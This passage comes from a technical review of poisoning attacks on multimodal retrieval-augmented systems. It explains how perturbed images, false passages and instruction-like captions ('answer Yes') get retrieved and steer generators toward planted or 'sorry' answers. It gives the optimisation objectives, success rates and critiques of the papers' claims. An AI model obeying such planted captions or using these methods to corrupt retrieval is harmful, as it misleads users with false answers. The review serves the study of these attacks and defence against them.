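Halving the steps made almost no difference, so an attacker can save time that way. The other two substitutions weakened the black-box attack considerably. With Mistral's captions, the rate of the attacker's answer fell by half. With DALL·E 3's pictures, retrieval fell by more than half. Ha and colleagues conclude that performance stays consistent across the two image generators, which fairly describes the attack with retriever access but not the black-box attack, because there the attacker can't repair a picture that CLIP ranks too low.

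With retriever access, the perturbation made up for the poorer pictures and brought retrieval to 100% in all three tests. It is unclear why the perturbation brought retrieval to only 88.8% with the default tools. Even when retrieval was 100%, Mistral's captions produced the attacker's answer less often than GPT-4's did. This is what one would expect if the perturbation only helps with retrieval and the entry's content determines the reply.

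A caption-reading reranker again helped the black-box attacker. The rate at which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer rose to 31.2% with pictures from DALL·E 3 and to 21.6% with captions from Mistral, both below the 40.0% reached with the default tools in the same system.

### The low rate on WebQA

On WebQA, the same attack's entries were retrieved more often but changed fewer answers. In the black-box form without a reranker, the poisoned entry reached LLaVA for 58.1% of questions, and the score for the attacker's answer was 19.4%. When the attacker had access to the retriever, retrieval rose to 99.8%, but the score rose only to 23.0%. Scores were lower with Qwen-VL-Chat, between 15.3% and 19.7% across all the arrangements.

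Ha and colleagues attribute this to the generator receiving two entries for a WebQA question. The attacker adds only one, so the other can be genuine and give the model a chance to answer correctly.

This probably happens, but it can explain only part of the low score. When the attacker had retriever access, the system fetched 10.9% of the genuine entries, or about 0.22 per question, since each question had two. The poisoned entry nearly always took one of the two places, so a genuine entry could have appeared beside it for at most about 22% of the questions. In the other 78%, the second entry was some other picture. Even if all of the attacker's successes came from that 78%, the attack would have worked on only about 29% of those questions.

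LLaVA's general weakness on WebQA is probably a larger factor. Before any attack, the system scored only 26.0% for correct answers there, against 59.2% on MultimodalQA. If genuine pictures lead to the correct answer only about a quarter of the time, false pictures are unlikely to lead to the planted answer much more often. The planted answers scored 23.0%, close to that 26.0%. Many WebQA questions also need two pictures, so a single false one may supply only part of the evidence for the wrong answer.

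The scoring makes the figure harder to interpret, because a reply may contain the attacker's key terms by chance. Ha and colleagues measured how often this happens without an effective attack, but they did so only for MultimodalQA, not for WebQA. The fall in correct answers from 26.0% to 16.0% is clearer evidence that the attack did some harm.

### When the question includes a picture

When the user supplies a picture with the question, as in Liu and colleagues' system, the attacker needs an entry that resembles both. In one example, the user submits a photograph of a Boeing 707 and asks who developed the aircraft. The attacker wants the system to answer Aerovision Industries, a company that does not exist.

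As in PoisonedRAG, the planted text opens with the user's question and continues with a false passage, here about the invented company. GPT-4o writes the passage and revises it until the model itself gives the planted answer after reading it. Most passages worked on the first attempt. The attacker then paraphrases the passage to get five versions, one for each poisoned entry.

The two forms of the attack use different pictures. The "dirty-label" form pairs the text with an exact copy of the user's picture. For a given text, no other picture could match the query better, and the attacker can know this without access to the retriever. But the picture contradicts the text, since a photograph of a Boeing illustrates an account of Aerovision Industries. A moderator who compares the two might notice.

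The "clean-label" form is meant to pass such a check. DALL·E 3 generates a picture to suit the false passage, so the picture and text agree. The generated aircraft may look little like the one in the user's photograph, so the attacker, who needs full access to the retriever for this form, perturbs it. If I_Q and T_Q are the user's picture and words, B the generated picture, T_P the false text and δ the perturbation, the aim is to:

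maximise cos(f(I_Q, T_Q), f(B + δ, T_P)), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value

The function f gives one embedding for a picture and text together. This attacker moves the embedding of a whole entry towards that of a whole query, while Ha and colleagues' attacker moves the embedding of a picture towards that of a written question.

Liu and colleagues chose 50 target questions from each of two benchmarks, InfoSeek and OVEN, and added five entries per question. They tested eight generators, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and gave each the three highest-ranked entries. The answer figures below are averages over all eight generators.

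| Benchmark and attack | Poisoned entries retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, none | – | – | 94% |
| InfoSeek, clean-label | 97% | 90% | 6% |
| InfoSeek, dirty-label | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| OVEN, none | – | – | 81% |
| OVEN, clean-label | 95% | 86% | 11% |
| OVEN, dirty-label | 100% | 94% | 4% |

The clean-label attack on InfoSeek succeeded on 86% to 94% of questions, depending on the generator. With 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points, so small differences between generators mean little. The rate was 86% for GPT-4o, although the attacker had used that model to refine the passages, so the attack evidently did not depend on targeting the model that had helped to write them. All eight generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might handle conflicting evidence differently.

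The dirty-label attack and Ha and colleagues' test of false captions both combined a genuine picture with a false text. The dirty-label attack succeeded for nearly every question, but in Ha and colleagues' test the attacker's answer was no more common than with a blank image. One difference is in the questions. LLaVA could count the characters in *Twelfth Night* from the picture and reject the caption, but a photograph of an aircraft doesn't show who developed it, so the generator has to rely on the text or on its own memory. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which includes the dirty-label attack among others, also notes that when a system checks poorly whether pictures and texts agree, an attacker can keep the picture fixed and attack only the text.

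### Which parts of the attack matter

Removing the question from the start of the text weakened the clean-label attack more than the dirty-label one. The dirty-label attack still produced the attacker's answer for 76% of questions on both benchmarks, while the clean-label attack fell to 32% on InfoSeek and 36% on OVEN. An exact copy of the user's picture can make up for a weaker text match better than a perturbed picture can. With the question in place but no perturbation, the clean-label attack produced the attacker's answer for 28% of questions on InfoSeek and 22% on OVEN.

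The attack also succeeded less often when the permitted perturbation was smaller. Liu and colleagues normally allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 levels out of 255, an eighth of the scale. At that limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer for 94% of InfoSeek questions, compared with 88% at a limit of 16 and 74% at a limit of 8. On OVEN, the figures for the same limits were 88%, 84% and 64%. Larger perturbations are easier to see. The paper claims that human reviewers would still struggle to detect them at 32 levels and includes sample images as support, but it reports no test with reviewers.

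The choice of target had a smaller effect. When the attacker brought the generated picture close to the user's picture alone, instead of bringing the whole entry close to the whole query, the poisoned entry was retrieved slightly less often, but the rate at which the generator gave the attacker's answer fell considerably more. This may be because even a small loss in retrieval lets a genuine entry into the results, where the generator can use it.

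Changing the retriever made little difference to the dirty-label form, because a copied picture matches the original in any encoder. With two different versions of CLIP, it still produced the attacker's answer for 98% and 96% of InfoSeek questions. The clean-label form's success rate fell from 94% to 86% and 76%, because it relies on a perturbation whose effect depends on the encoder and on how well the attacker tuned it.

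### Filling every place in the results

The number of poisoned entries probably explains much of the difference between these success rates and Ha and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues' attacker adds five entries for each question, and the system retrieves three. If the attack on retrieval works perfectly, the generator receives three versions of the same falsehood and no genuine entry.

They tested this by changing how many entries the system fetched. When it fetched no more than the five poisoned entries, the dirty-label attack produced the attacker's answer almost every time on InfoSeek, and the clean-label attack did so about 90% of the time. When it fetched more than five, the rest had to be genuine, and the clean-label rate fell to around 30% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and around 60% with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. The dirty-label rate stayed above 80%. When the attacker added ten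 entries, both attacks again succeeded nearly every time.

Liu and colleagues attribute the clean-label drop to the pictures. A generated aircraft looks different from the one in the user's photograph, while a genuine entry shows the right aircraft, so a capable model can tell which entry is relevant. In the dirty-label form, the poisoned entry contains the same picture the user supplied, so a model that chooses between entries by comparing pictures will tend to choose the poisoned one.

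A single dirty-label entry is sometimes enough to produce the attacker's answer. In one defence test, only one of the five copies remained for each question, and it took one of the three places in the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer for 54% of InfoSeek questions and 78% of OVEN questions. The rate was only 23.0% on WebQA, where the poisoned entry took one of two places. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which difference matters most, but they do show that a genuine entry beside the false one doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

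### Does the attacker have the user's picture?

Liu and colleagues call the dirty-label form a "no-box" attack because the attacker has no access to the knowledge base, the retriever or the generator. But the attacker does have the exact picture that the user will submit, and the dirty-label entry contains a copy of it. The clean-label entry has a different picture, which the attacker tunes to the embedding of the user's picture and question. In both forms, the attacker also gives the user's picture to the language model that writes the false passage.

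This assumption is reasonable when many people submit the same file, such as a manufacturer's product photograph or a widely shared news picture, but much less plausible when users take their own photographs. An attacker can guess that somebody will photograph a well-known building and ask its name, but can't predict the angle, the light or who will be in front of it.

A simplified calculation with invented values shows what might happen with a different photograph. Suppose the retriever averages the picture similarity and the text similarity, and the similarities are as follows.

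| Entry | Picture similarity | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entry on the aircraft | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Poisoned copy, user submits the same picture | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Poisoned copy, user submits another photograph of the aircraft | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Poisoned copy, user submits a very different photograph | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.575 |

In the third row, the copied picture has no advantage over the genuine one, but the poisoned entry still wins because its text repeats the question. In the last row, the text match is no longer enough. The user's wording may also vary, which would reduce the text similarity.

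Liu and colleagues did not report a test with a second photograph of the same subject. On InfoSeek, poisoned entries filled 31% of the retrieved places when the entry contained the user's question and a generated picture with no perturbation, and 100% when it contained the user's exact picture. Another photograph of the same aircraft would probably match better than the generated picture but less well than the exact copy, so the rate should fall between these figures.

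### Aiming at a category of pictures

The attack in *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works without the user's exact picture. The attacker chooses a category, such as a particular protected animal, and a question, such as whether it is legal to hunt and eat it. They collect other pictures from the same category, compute their embeddings, sort these into groups and find the centre of each group. The centres stand in for the user's unknown picture, so the attacker perturbs the poisoned pictures to bring their embeddings close to these centres.

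The system in these tests works in a different order from Liu and colleagues'. The retriever first compares the user's picture only with the stored pictures. A reranker then compares the user's picture and question with the texts from the retrieved entries, and a language model answers from the five highest-ranked texts. The attacker knows the internals of both components, and tunes the pictures to the retriever and the texts to the reranker.

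With five poisoned entries per question, Yu and colleagues obtained the attacker's answer for 87% of questions on Encyclopedic-VQA, whose knowledge base had two million entries, and 83% on InfoSeek, using a 100,000-entry version of its knowledge base. The reranker gave no protection, since the attack succeeded for 83% of questions on both datasets without it. PoisonedRAG, the text-only attack, succeeded for only 2% and 1% of questions respectively, because its texts came without images that the retriever would match. When the retriever passed on 50 entries instead of five, the attack's success rate with the default image encoder fell from 83% to 65%.

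These results show that an attacker doesn't need the exact picture, at least when the pictures in a category look alike. They don't show how much less often the attack succeeds without it, because Yu and colleagues' system differs from Liu and colleagues' in other ways. Most importantly, the language models that write its answers, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, work from text, so they cannot reject a false text for contradicting a picture.

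Yu and colleagues also say their entries are hard for people to notice because the false text appears to match the picture. But the attacker starts with pictures from a different category than the target and adds only faint noise, so a person would see a picture of one thing with text describing another, as in the dirty-label attack.

In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also extended a local attack from single queries to a whole class of them. They report that one poisoned entry is enough to change the answer to a single target query, fewer than the five per question in the other two studies of queries with pictures.

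An attacker who targets a category still needs to know what users will ask about. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that most existing attacks become substantially weaker without this knowledge. Medical images are a hard case for the attacker because chest X-rays of different patients look so similar that many genuine entries lie close to any query. A few poisoned entries prepared without knowing the query would usually rank below too many genuine ones to reach the generator.

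## How can one entry spoil the answers to every question?

An entry prepared for one question or one category of pictures does not affect the system's other answers. A global attacker wants one entry, or a handful, to outrank the genuine material for every question. This is possible because of how CLIP and similar models arrange their embeddings, even though a picture that resembles a question about chairs would not be expected to resemble one about tennis players too.

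### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP embeds images and texts in completely separate regions, and named this separation the modality gap. Even a caption and the picture it describes have quite different embeddings. In a sample of 5,000 captioned photographs, two texts chosen at random had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, and two images 0.47. Vectors pointing in random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would average about 0, so each region is a narrow cone. Every embedding has length 1, and the distance between the average image and the average text was 0.82.

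Their explanation begins before training. The two encoders start with random weights, and each one happens to send all its outputs into its own cone. Training then does little to bring the cones together, because it rewards a true pair only for scoring higher than false ones. For an image x with its own caption y₁ and other captions y₂ to y_N, one half of CLIP's training tries to bring this fraction close to 1:

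exp(x · y₁ / τ) / [exp(x · y₁ / τ) + … + exp(x · y_N / τ)]

The other half does the same for each caption against the images. The number τ, called the temperature, is 0.01 in the finished model. Suppose the true pair scores 0.31 and a false pair scores 0.01. Dividing the difference of 0.30 by 0.01 gives 30, so the true pair's term is e^30, or about ten trillion, times the false pair's. The fraction is already almost exactly 1, so training would gain almost nothing by raising the true pair's score from 0.31 to 0.9.

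*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts that the training loss rose when Liang and Zhang's team moved the two regions towards each other by hand. Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to this kind of training itself, because a simulation that removed the proposed causes, including the different starting cones, still ended with a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, such as insufficient training and biased training data. It also notes that trying to narrow the gap in a finished model can make the model perform worse, so a developer can't simply shift the two regions together.

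An attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If all the questions lie in one region and all the genuine pictures in another, a picture placed among the questions will be closer to them than any genuine picture is.

### The gap in angles

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so a flat drawing can show the effect. Suppose three questions lie at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and three genuine images lie at 70, 80 and 90 degrees. The attacker adds an image at 10 degrees, in the middle of the questions.

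| Question | Genuine image at 70° | Genuine image at 80° | Genuine image at 90° | Poisoned image at 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| 10° | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| 20° | 0.643 | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.985 |

The poisoned image wins all three rankings easily. It doesn't have to show anything relevant to any of the questions.

The flat drawing is flawed because the image at 70 degrees is the nearest genuine image to every question, so this retriever would have worked badly even before the attack. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each question can have its own nearest image even though all the images are far away.

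Now suppose the questions are at 0, 40 and 80 degrees and each has a matching image only 2 degrees away. The attacker again places an image in the middle, at 40 degrees.

| Question | Its own genuine image, 2° away | Poisoned image at 40° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.999 | 0.766 |
| 40° | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 80° | 0.999 | 0.766 |

The poisoned image ranks first only for the question at the same angle. The questions here are further apart than in the earlier example, and their matching images are closer to them, but the closer images alone are enough to produce this result. With questions at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and a matching image 2 degrees from each, a poisoned image at 10 degrees would score 0.985 for the two outer questions, while their matching images would score 0.999 and rank above it. A retriever with little modality gap should therefore be harder to attack with one image.

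### The same effect in a real model

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured these similarities in ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images, sound and other inputs in one space. A hub is an item that lies unusually close to many unrelated queries. Their queries were captions from COCO, and the angles below follow from their average cosines.

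| Caption compared with | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| A random image | 0.014 | 89° |
| Another caption | 0.219 | 77° |
| Its own image | 0.311 | 72° |
| The poisoned image | 0.392 | 67° |
| The centre of all the captions | 0.454 | 63° |

The genuine images are about as far from their captions as in the first drawing, but the captions are much more spread out. As a result, the poisoned image is only about 5 degrees closer to a typical caption than that caption's own image is.

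It may seem odd that the centre of the captions scores 0.454 when two captions score only 0.219 with each other. Let q₁ to q_n be question embeddings of length 1 and c their average. The squared length of c equals the average of all the products qᵢ · qⱼ, which is close to s, the average similarity between two questions, when n is large. The average cosine between a question and c is then:

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · c) / ‖c‖ = ‖c‖² / ‖c‖ = ‖c‖ ≈ √s

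When s is 0.219, √s is 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. A central image can therefore outrank a genuine match, on average, when √s is higher than the genuine match's score. This is true in ImageBind, where √s is 0.47 and a genuine match scores 0.31. If genuine matches scored 0.8, even a perfectly central image would usually rank below them.

The attacker computed the centre from 100 randomly chosen captions and perturbed an ordinary photograph towards it, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. One such picture, added to 5,000 genuine images, came first for an average of 85.1% of 25,000 captions. By comparison, the natural image that came first most often did so for 102 captions. With half the permitted change, the poisoned picture still came first for 62.8% of captions.

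A single poisoned entry can take only one place in the list of retrieved results. The share of captions for which the genuine image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share for which it ranked in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. How much evidence one poisoned entry removes therefore depends on how many entries the generator receives.

The same team also attacked a system that uses images to search for images, where the queries and the stored pictures lie in the same region. With ImageBind, the poisoned picture came first for only 5.5% of queries. This fits the explanation from the gap, but the test also used a different collection, of 200 bird photographs, which may have affected the result. None of these tests included a generator.

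### Two objectives

Ha and colleagues built two global attacks on a complete system. The attacker in one of them has white-box access to the retriever alone and adds five entries. The aim is to find an image I that maximises its summed similarity to all d questions:

cos(f_I(I), f_T(Q₁)) + … + cos(f_I(I), f_T(Q_d))

f_I and f_T are again CLIP's image and text encoders. The image starts as random noise and its pixels can change without limit, so it doesn't have to look like anything. When every question's embedding has length 1, the sum of the similarities equals the similarity between the image's embedding and the sum of the questions' embeddings. The best image embedding therefore points in the direction of the questions' average, and the attacker doesn't have to balance the questions one by one.

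The formula measures how close the image is to the questions, not how many rankings it wins, and it leaves out the genuine pictures. In the second drawing, the image at 40 degrees has the highest possible sum, 0.766 + 1 + 0.766 = 2.53, yet it wins only one of the three rankings. The attack works only because the gap keeps the genuine pictures so far from the questions. The position of the two regions also varies arbitrarily between models, as *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found for several versions of CLIP, so an image tuned to one retriever may not be close to the questions in another.

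In the other attack, the attacker has white-box access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator, but adds only one entry. The image now has to maximise a weighted sum:

λ₁R + λ₂K + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)G

R is the summed similarity from before. K adds up, over all questions, the logarithm of the probability that the reranker outputs "Yes" for the poisoned entry. G does the same for the probability that the generator outputs "sorry" given the poisoned entry and the other retrieved material. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

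The logarithms make the procedure concentrate on the questions where "sorry" is still unlikely. Raising the probability of "sorry" from 0.01 to 0.1 for one question adds 2.3 to G, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. This helps an attacker who wants the same reply to every question, not just a high average probability.

Two statements in the paper could mislead a reader about this attack. Ha and colleagues describe retraining the retriever, reranker and generator, but their formula changes only the picture, not the models. They also write that setting both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero gives the retriever-only attack, but this would leave only the generator's part. The retriever-only attack corresponds to a λ₁ of 1 and a λ₂ of 0.

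Both attacks tune the image on the same questions the experiment then asks. The hubness results suggest that an image tuned on a sample can also rank first for new questions of the same kind, but they cover only the retrieval condition.

### What the caption does

The attacker gives the poisoned image a caption saying that the entry is relevant to every question and that the model should answer "Yes". This is meant for a reranker that takes captions as input and scores each entry by the probability it assigns to "Yes". The caption can't affect CLIP's ranking of the pictures.

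Suppose a genuine entry has a probability of 0.88 for "Yes". A noisy image with a neutral caption might get raw scores of 0 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", which give a probability of 0.12. If the false caption raises the "Yes" score to 5, the poisoned entry's probability becomes e^5 / (e^5 + e^2), or 0.95, and it ranks above the genuine entry. The caption works as an instruction, and neither it nor the image relates to the user's question.

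Ha and colleagues tried five other captions in the attack with retriever access, all claiming relevance in general terms. They report the same strong loss of retrieval and accuracy each time, and conclude that the wording needn't be carefully crafted. The test is probably weaker evidence than that, because this attacker adds five entries, which is as many as the reranker receives. If all five candidates are poisoned, the reranker can only choose poisoned entries, whatever the captions contain. A caption about something unrelated would have been a useful comparison.

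The full-access attack gives better evidence, because its one poisoned entry has to compete with four others. The ablation on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, run with Qwen-VL-Chat on MultimodalQA, covered 14 weightings. In 12 of them, fewer genuine entries survived when the reranker read captions than when it saw only pictures. Without an attack, captions help the reranker find the genuine entry. So the false caption does seem to help the attack, though the weighting used for the main results is one of the two exceptions.

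### Results

The table gives recall of the genuine entries and accuracy. The knowledge bases were small, with 229 entries for MultimodalQA and 2,115 for WebQA.

| Benchmark, model and reranking | Accuracy before attack | Retriever access, five entries: recall | Retriever access, five entries: accuracy | Full access, one entry: recall | Full access, one entry: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, LLaVA, none | 59.2% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
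| MultimodalQA, LLaVA, pictures only | 51.2% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| MultimodalQA, LLaVA, pictures and captions | 56.8% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| MultimodalQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 56.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| MultimodalQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures only | 46.4% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| MultimodalQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures and captions | 55.2% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
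| WebQA, LLaVA, none | 26.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 44.9% | 0.4% |
| WebQA, LLaVA, pictures only | 25.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 41.7% | 0.6% |
| WebQA, LLaVA, pictures and captions | 26.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 55.0% | 0.3% |
| WebQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 21.3% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 44.5% | 0.1% |
| WebQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures only | 21.1% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| WebQA, Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures and captions | 22.7% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

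When the attacker had access to the retriever, the attack kept nearly all the genuine evidence out of the results. The retriever returned the genuine picture for two of 125 questions on MultimodalQA and for almost none on WebQA. Adding a reranker did not change these figures, as one would expect if the five poisoned entries filled all five places on its list.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of poisoned entries. Its overview of the attacks lists five for the retriever-only attack and one for the full-access attack, but its definition of recall reverses these numbers, and according to a later passage the retriever-only attack needs just one. The WebQA results settle the question, because a single poisoned entry couldn't have kept genuine entries out of both places in the generator's input.

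### Losing the evidence and controlling the answer

Even where the attack with retriever access left the model with no evidence, the model still answered some questions correctly. On WebQA, accuracy was 12.7% to 15.0%, about 50% to 70% of its level before the attack. On MultimodalQA, it was 8.8%, or 11 questions, in all six cells.

Neither model could answer these questions without retrieved material, so with only noise to go on, both should have scored close to zero. The caption may explain the remaining correct answers. It includes an instruction to answer "Yes", and the generator receives it too. A generator that followed this instruction would be right whenever the true answer was yes, so two different models would get the same 11 questions right. This is a guess, because the tables don't list the replies. On WebQA, the scoring by key terms probably also gives credit for some words that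 match by chance.

Whatever the cause, this attacker removed the evidence but did not control how the generator replied, because the attack's objective did not include the reply.

In the full-access attack on WebQA, between 41.7% and 55.0% of the genuine entries still reached the generator, but accuracy was between 0.0% and 0.6%. The poisoned entry took one of the two places, and its pixels made the generator output an apology even when a genuine picture was in the other. A defence that checked only whether the system still retrieved genuine entries would have missed most of this damage.

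Users would also quickly notice that the system is broken if it answered "sorry" to every question. They may take longer to notice that it has lost its evidence, because it still gives answers, usually wrong ones, and a single wrong answer may not look unusual.

On MultimodalQA, the generator receives only one entry, so the poisoned picture can't affect the reply unless it also ranks first. The attack's weakest full-access result there came with LLaVA reranking by pictures alone. The genuine picture still reached the generator for 38 questions, and the system answered 29 correctly, a ratio of 76%. Before the attack, the figures were 83 and 64, or 77%. The generator apparently worked as well as before when it received the genuine picture, which suggests that the attack failed at the reranking stage.

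Ha and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned entries matters more than full access. This holds for retrieval in every cell of the table, but for accuracy in only four of the twelve, all on MultimodalQA. Their experiment also changes the number of entries and the attacker's access at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Testing five entries with full access, or one with retriever access, would have helped separate them.

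They also write that the poisoned material makes the models disregard what they already know, but that is hard to show with questions the models couldn't answer from their own knowledge.

### Where the 0% holds

According to the abstract, the global attack "completely disrupts model generation to 0% accuracy" with one entry. Only one of the twelve results is 0%, on WebQA with Qwen-VL-Chat as both generator and reranker, and with the reranker reading captions. The other five WebQA results, at 0.1% to 0.6%, are close enough to make the claim fair for WebQA, but it isn't fair for MultimodalQA, where accuracy under the same attack ranged from 1.6% to 23.2%.

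WebQA accuracy was also easier to bring down to zero because it was low to begin with. With LLaVA and no reranker, the full-access attack lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on WebQA and about 50 on MultimodalQA, so the loss was smaller on WebQA even though the result there looks more dramatic.

Elsewhere, the paper reports that the full-access attack on MultimodalQA reduces top-ranked retrieval of the genuine entry to 0.4% and makes the generator reply "sorry" every time. Neither claim matches the table, where genuine recall without reranking is 5.6% for LLaVA and 2.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat, and some answers are still correct. A figure of 0.4% is also impossible with 125 questions, since one question is 0.8%. The passage mentions genuine and poisoned entries being present together, which happens on WebQA, so it may name the wrong benchmark.

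### The choice of weights

The full-access attacker must choose how heavily to weight the retriever, reranker and generator. Ha and colleagues tried 14 weightings on MultimodalQA with Qwen-VL-Chat and concluded that the attack is not sensitive to the choice, but their results support this only for the system without a reranker.

| Reranking | Accuracy before attack | Lowest accuracy after attack | Highest accuracy after attack |
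|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Pictures only | 46.4% | 0.8% | 31.2% |
| Pictures and captions | 55.2% | 4.0% | 25.6% |

With a picture-only reranker, the attack could destroy the system's accuracy or reduce it by only a third, with no obvious pattern. In one case, moving a tenth of the total weight from the generator to the reranker raised accuracy from 3.2% to 28.0%, but moving more weight the same way eventually lowered it to 7.2%. This looks more like luck in the search for a good image than an effect of the weights. If so, some of the differences between cells in the main results are also luck, and the gap between LLaVA's 23.2% and Qwen-VL-Chat's 3.2% may have little to do with the two models.

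The lowest figures matter more to a defender than the average, because an attacker with full access can produce many candidate images, test each on copies of the models and add only the best. Each of the paper's runs took at most an hour.

### A reranker and generator of different makes

When one model both reranks and answers, the full-access attacker's picture has to influence only that model and CLIP. In Ha and colleagues' mixed system, LLaVA reranks and Qwen-VL-Chat answers, so the picture has to influence three models. The attack on this system mostly failed on MultimodalQA.

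| Benchmark and reranking | Genuine recall, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, pictures only | 66.4% → 60.0% | 49.6% → 47.2% |
| MultimodalQA, pictures and captions | 81.6% → 72.0% | 51.2% → 46.4% |
| WebQA, pictures only | 58.2% → 53.6% | 20.9% → 11.0% |
| WebQA, pictures and captions | 69.8% → 60.3% | 21.7% → 5.8% |

The system lost three correct answers out of 125 in the first row and six in the second. The list of settings includes a separate run for this exact combination of models, so the attacker prepared with access to the internals of all three and still couldn't find one picture that worked on them.

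Ha and colleagues suggest that the two models represent images differently, which makes it harder to satisfy both at once. Based on the recall figures, the attack seems to have failed at the ranking stages, since the genuine picture still reached the generator for most questions. The attacker had also given the generator's part very little weight on MultimodalQA, so the attacker's picture may not have been very good at producing "sorry" even when it reached the generator. Results varied erratically across weightings, so another run could have gone better for the attacker.

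With captions, the attack still cut accuracy on WebQA by nearly three quarters, although most of the genuine entries were still retrieved. The poisoned picture evidently influenced many replies even when it ranked second.

Using different models for reranking and generation didn't help against the attacker with retriever access, whose attack doesn't use either model. Its five entries cut the mixed system's accuracy to 8.8% on MultimodalQA and 14.6% on WebQA, much as they had when one model did both jobs.

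## How do local and global attacks compare when built by the same method?

Ha and colleagues' local attack starts from a generated picture that illustrates a false caption, while their global attack starts from random noise. Because the methods differ, comparing the two success rates can't separate the effect of the number of questions under attack from the effect of the method.

Shereen and colleagues used one method for both local and global attacks. They take an ordinary document page, adjust its pixels and add it to the knowledge base. The two attacks differ only in which questions the page should affect and what reply it should cause. Research on search engines usually treats the two aims as separate problems. *Led to Mislead* (2026), for example, distinguishes attacks that degrade search results in general from attacks that promote one document for one query.

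### One loss for both attacks

The attacker starts with a sample of likely questions and divides it into the questions the page should affect, Q⁺, and the questions it should leave alone, Q⁻. The procedure then adjusts the pixels to reduce a loss, a number that is lower the better the page serves the attacker. The loss is a weighted sum of a retrieval part and a generation part:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G

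For a poisoned page I′ and the retriever's similarity score S, the retrieval part is:

L_R = [sum of S(q, I′) over Q⁻] − [sum of S(q, I′) over Q⁺]

Reducing it moves the page closer to the target questions and further from the others. The generation part is:

L_G = [sum of −log p(attacker's answer) over Q⁺] + [sum of −log p(correct answer) over Q⁻]

Each p is the probability that the generator gives that answer when the poisoned page is among the pages it receives. Because −log p falls as p rises, minimising the sum over Q⁻ favours a page that leaves the other answers correct even if the retriever fetches it for the wrong question.

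The attack is local when Q⁺ contains one question and global when it contains every question, with attacks on a few questions falling in between. In the global case, Q⁻ is empty, so both sums over it disappear, and the attacker only has to bring the page close to all the questions and make one fixed reply likely. This is essentially Ha and colleagues' full-access objective without the reranker.

The retrieval sum over Q⁻ matters most for a local attack on CLIP. Because of the modality gap, CLIP places all the questions in one region, so a page that moves close to one question may also outrank the genuine pages for many others. The attacker can avoid this by aligning the page's embedding with q⁺ − m, where q⁺ is the target question and m is the average of the questions in Q⁻. This is the best direction if the attacker gives q⁺ and m equal weight. If s is the average similarity between two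 questions, q⁺ − m has a dot product of 1 − s with q⁺ and a length of about √(1 − s), so its cosine with the target is about √(1 − s). Its cosine with each of the other questions is about 0.

*Mind the Gap* measured s at 0.51 for CLIP's texts, which gives a cosine of 0.70 with the target. Genuine pairs in models of this kind score much lower, averaging about 0.31 in ImageBind. A page in this position would rank first for its own question but not near the top for the other questions.

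The published formula adds the scores instead of averaging them, so even two questions in Q⁻ would outweigh a single target. The best direction would be q⁺ − q₁ − q₂, and its dot product with the target is 1 − 2s, or −0.02. The procedure would then move the page away from the question it should match. Since the attack worked, the experiments presumably balanced the two groups in a way the formula omits.

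### The test collection and the models

Most of the results come from ViDoRe-V1-AI, a set of 100 questions and 1,000 pages from scientific documents about artificial intelligence. It belongs to a benchmark released with the ColPali retriever. According to *ColPali* (2024), the developers collected public PDFs, had Claude 3 Sonnet write questions about the pages, and asked human annotators to filter the questions. They kept the topic narrow so that the pages would be harder to tell apart. Each question has one relevant page.

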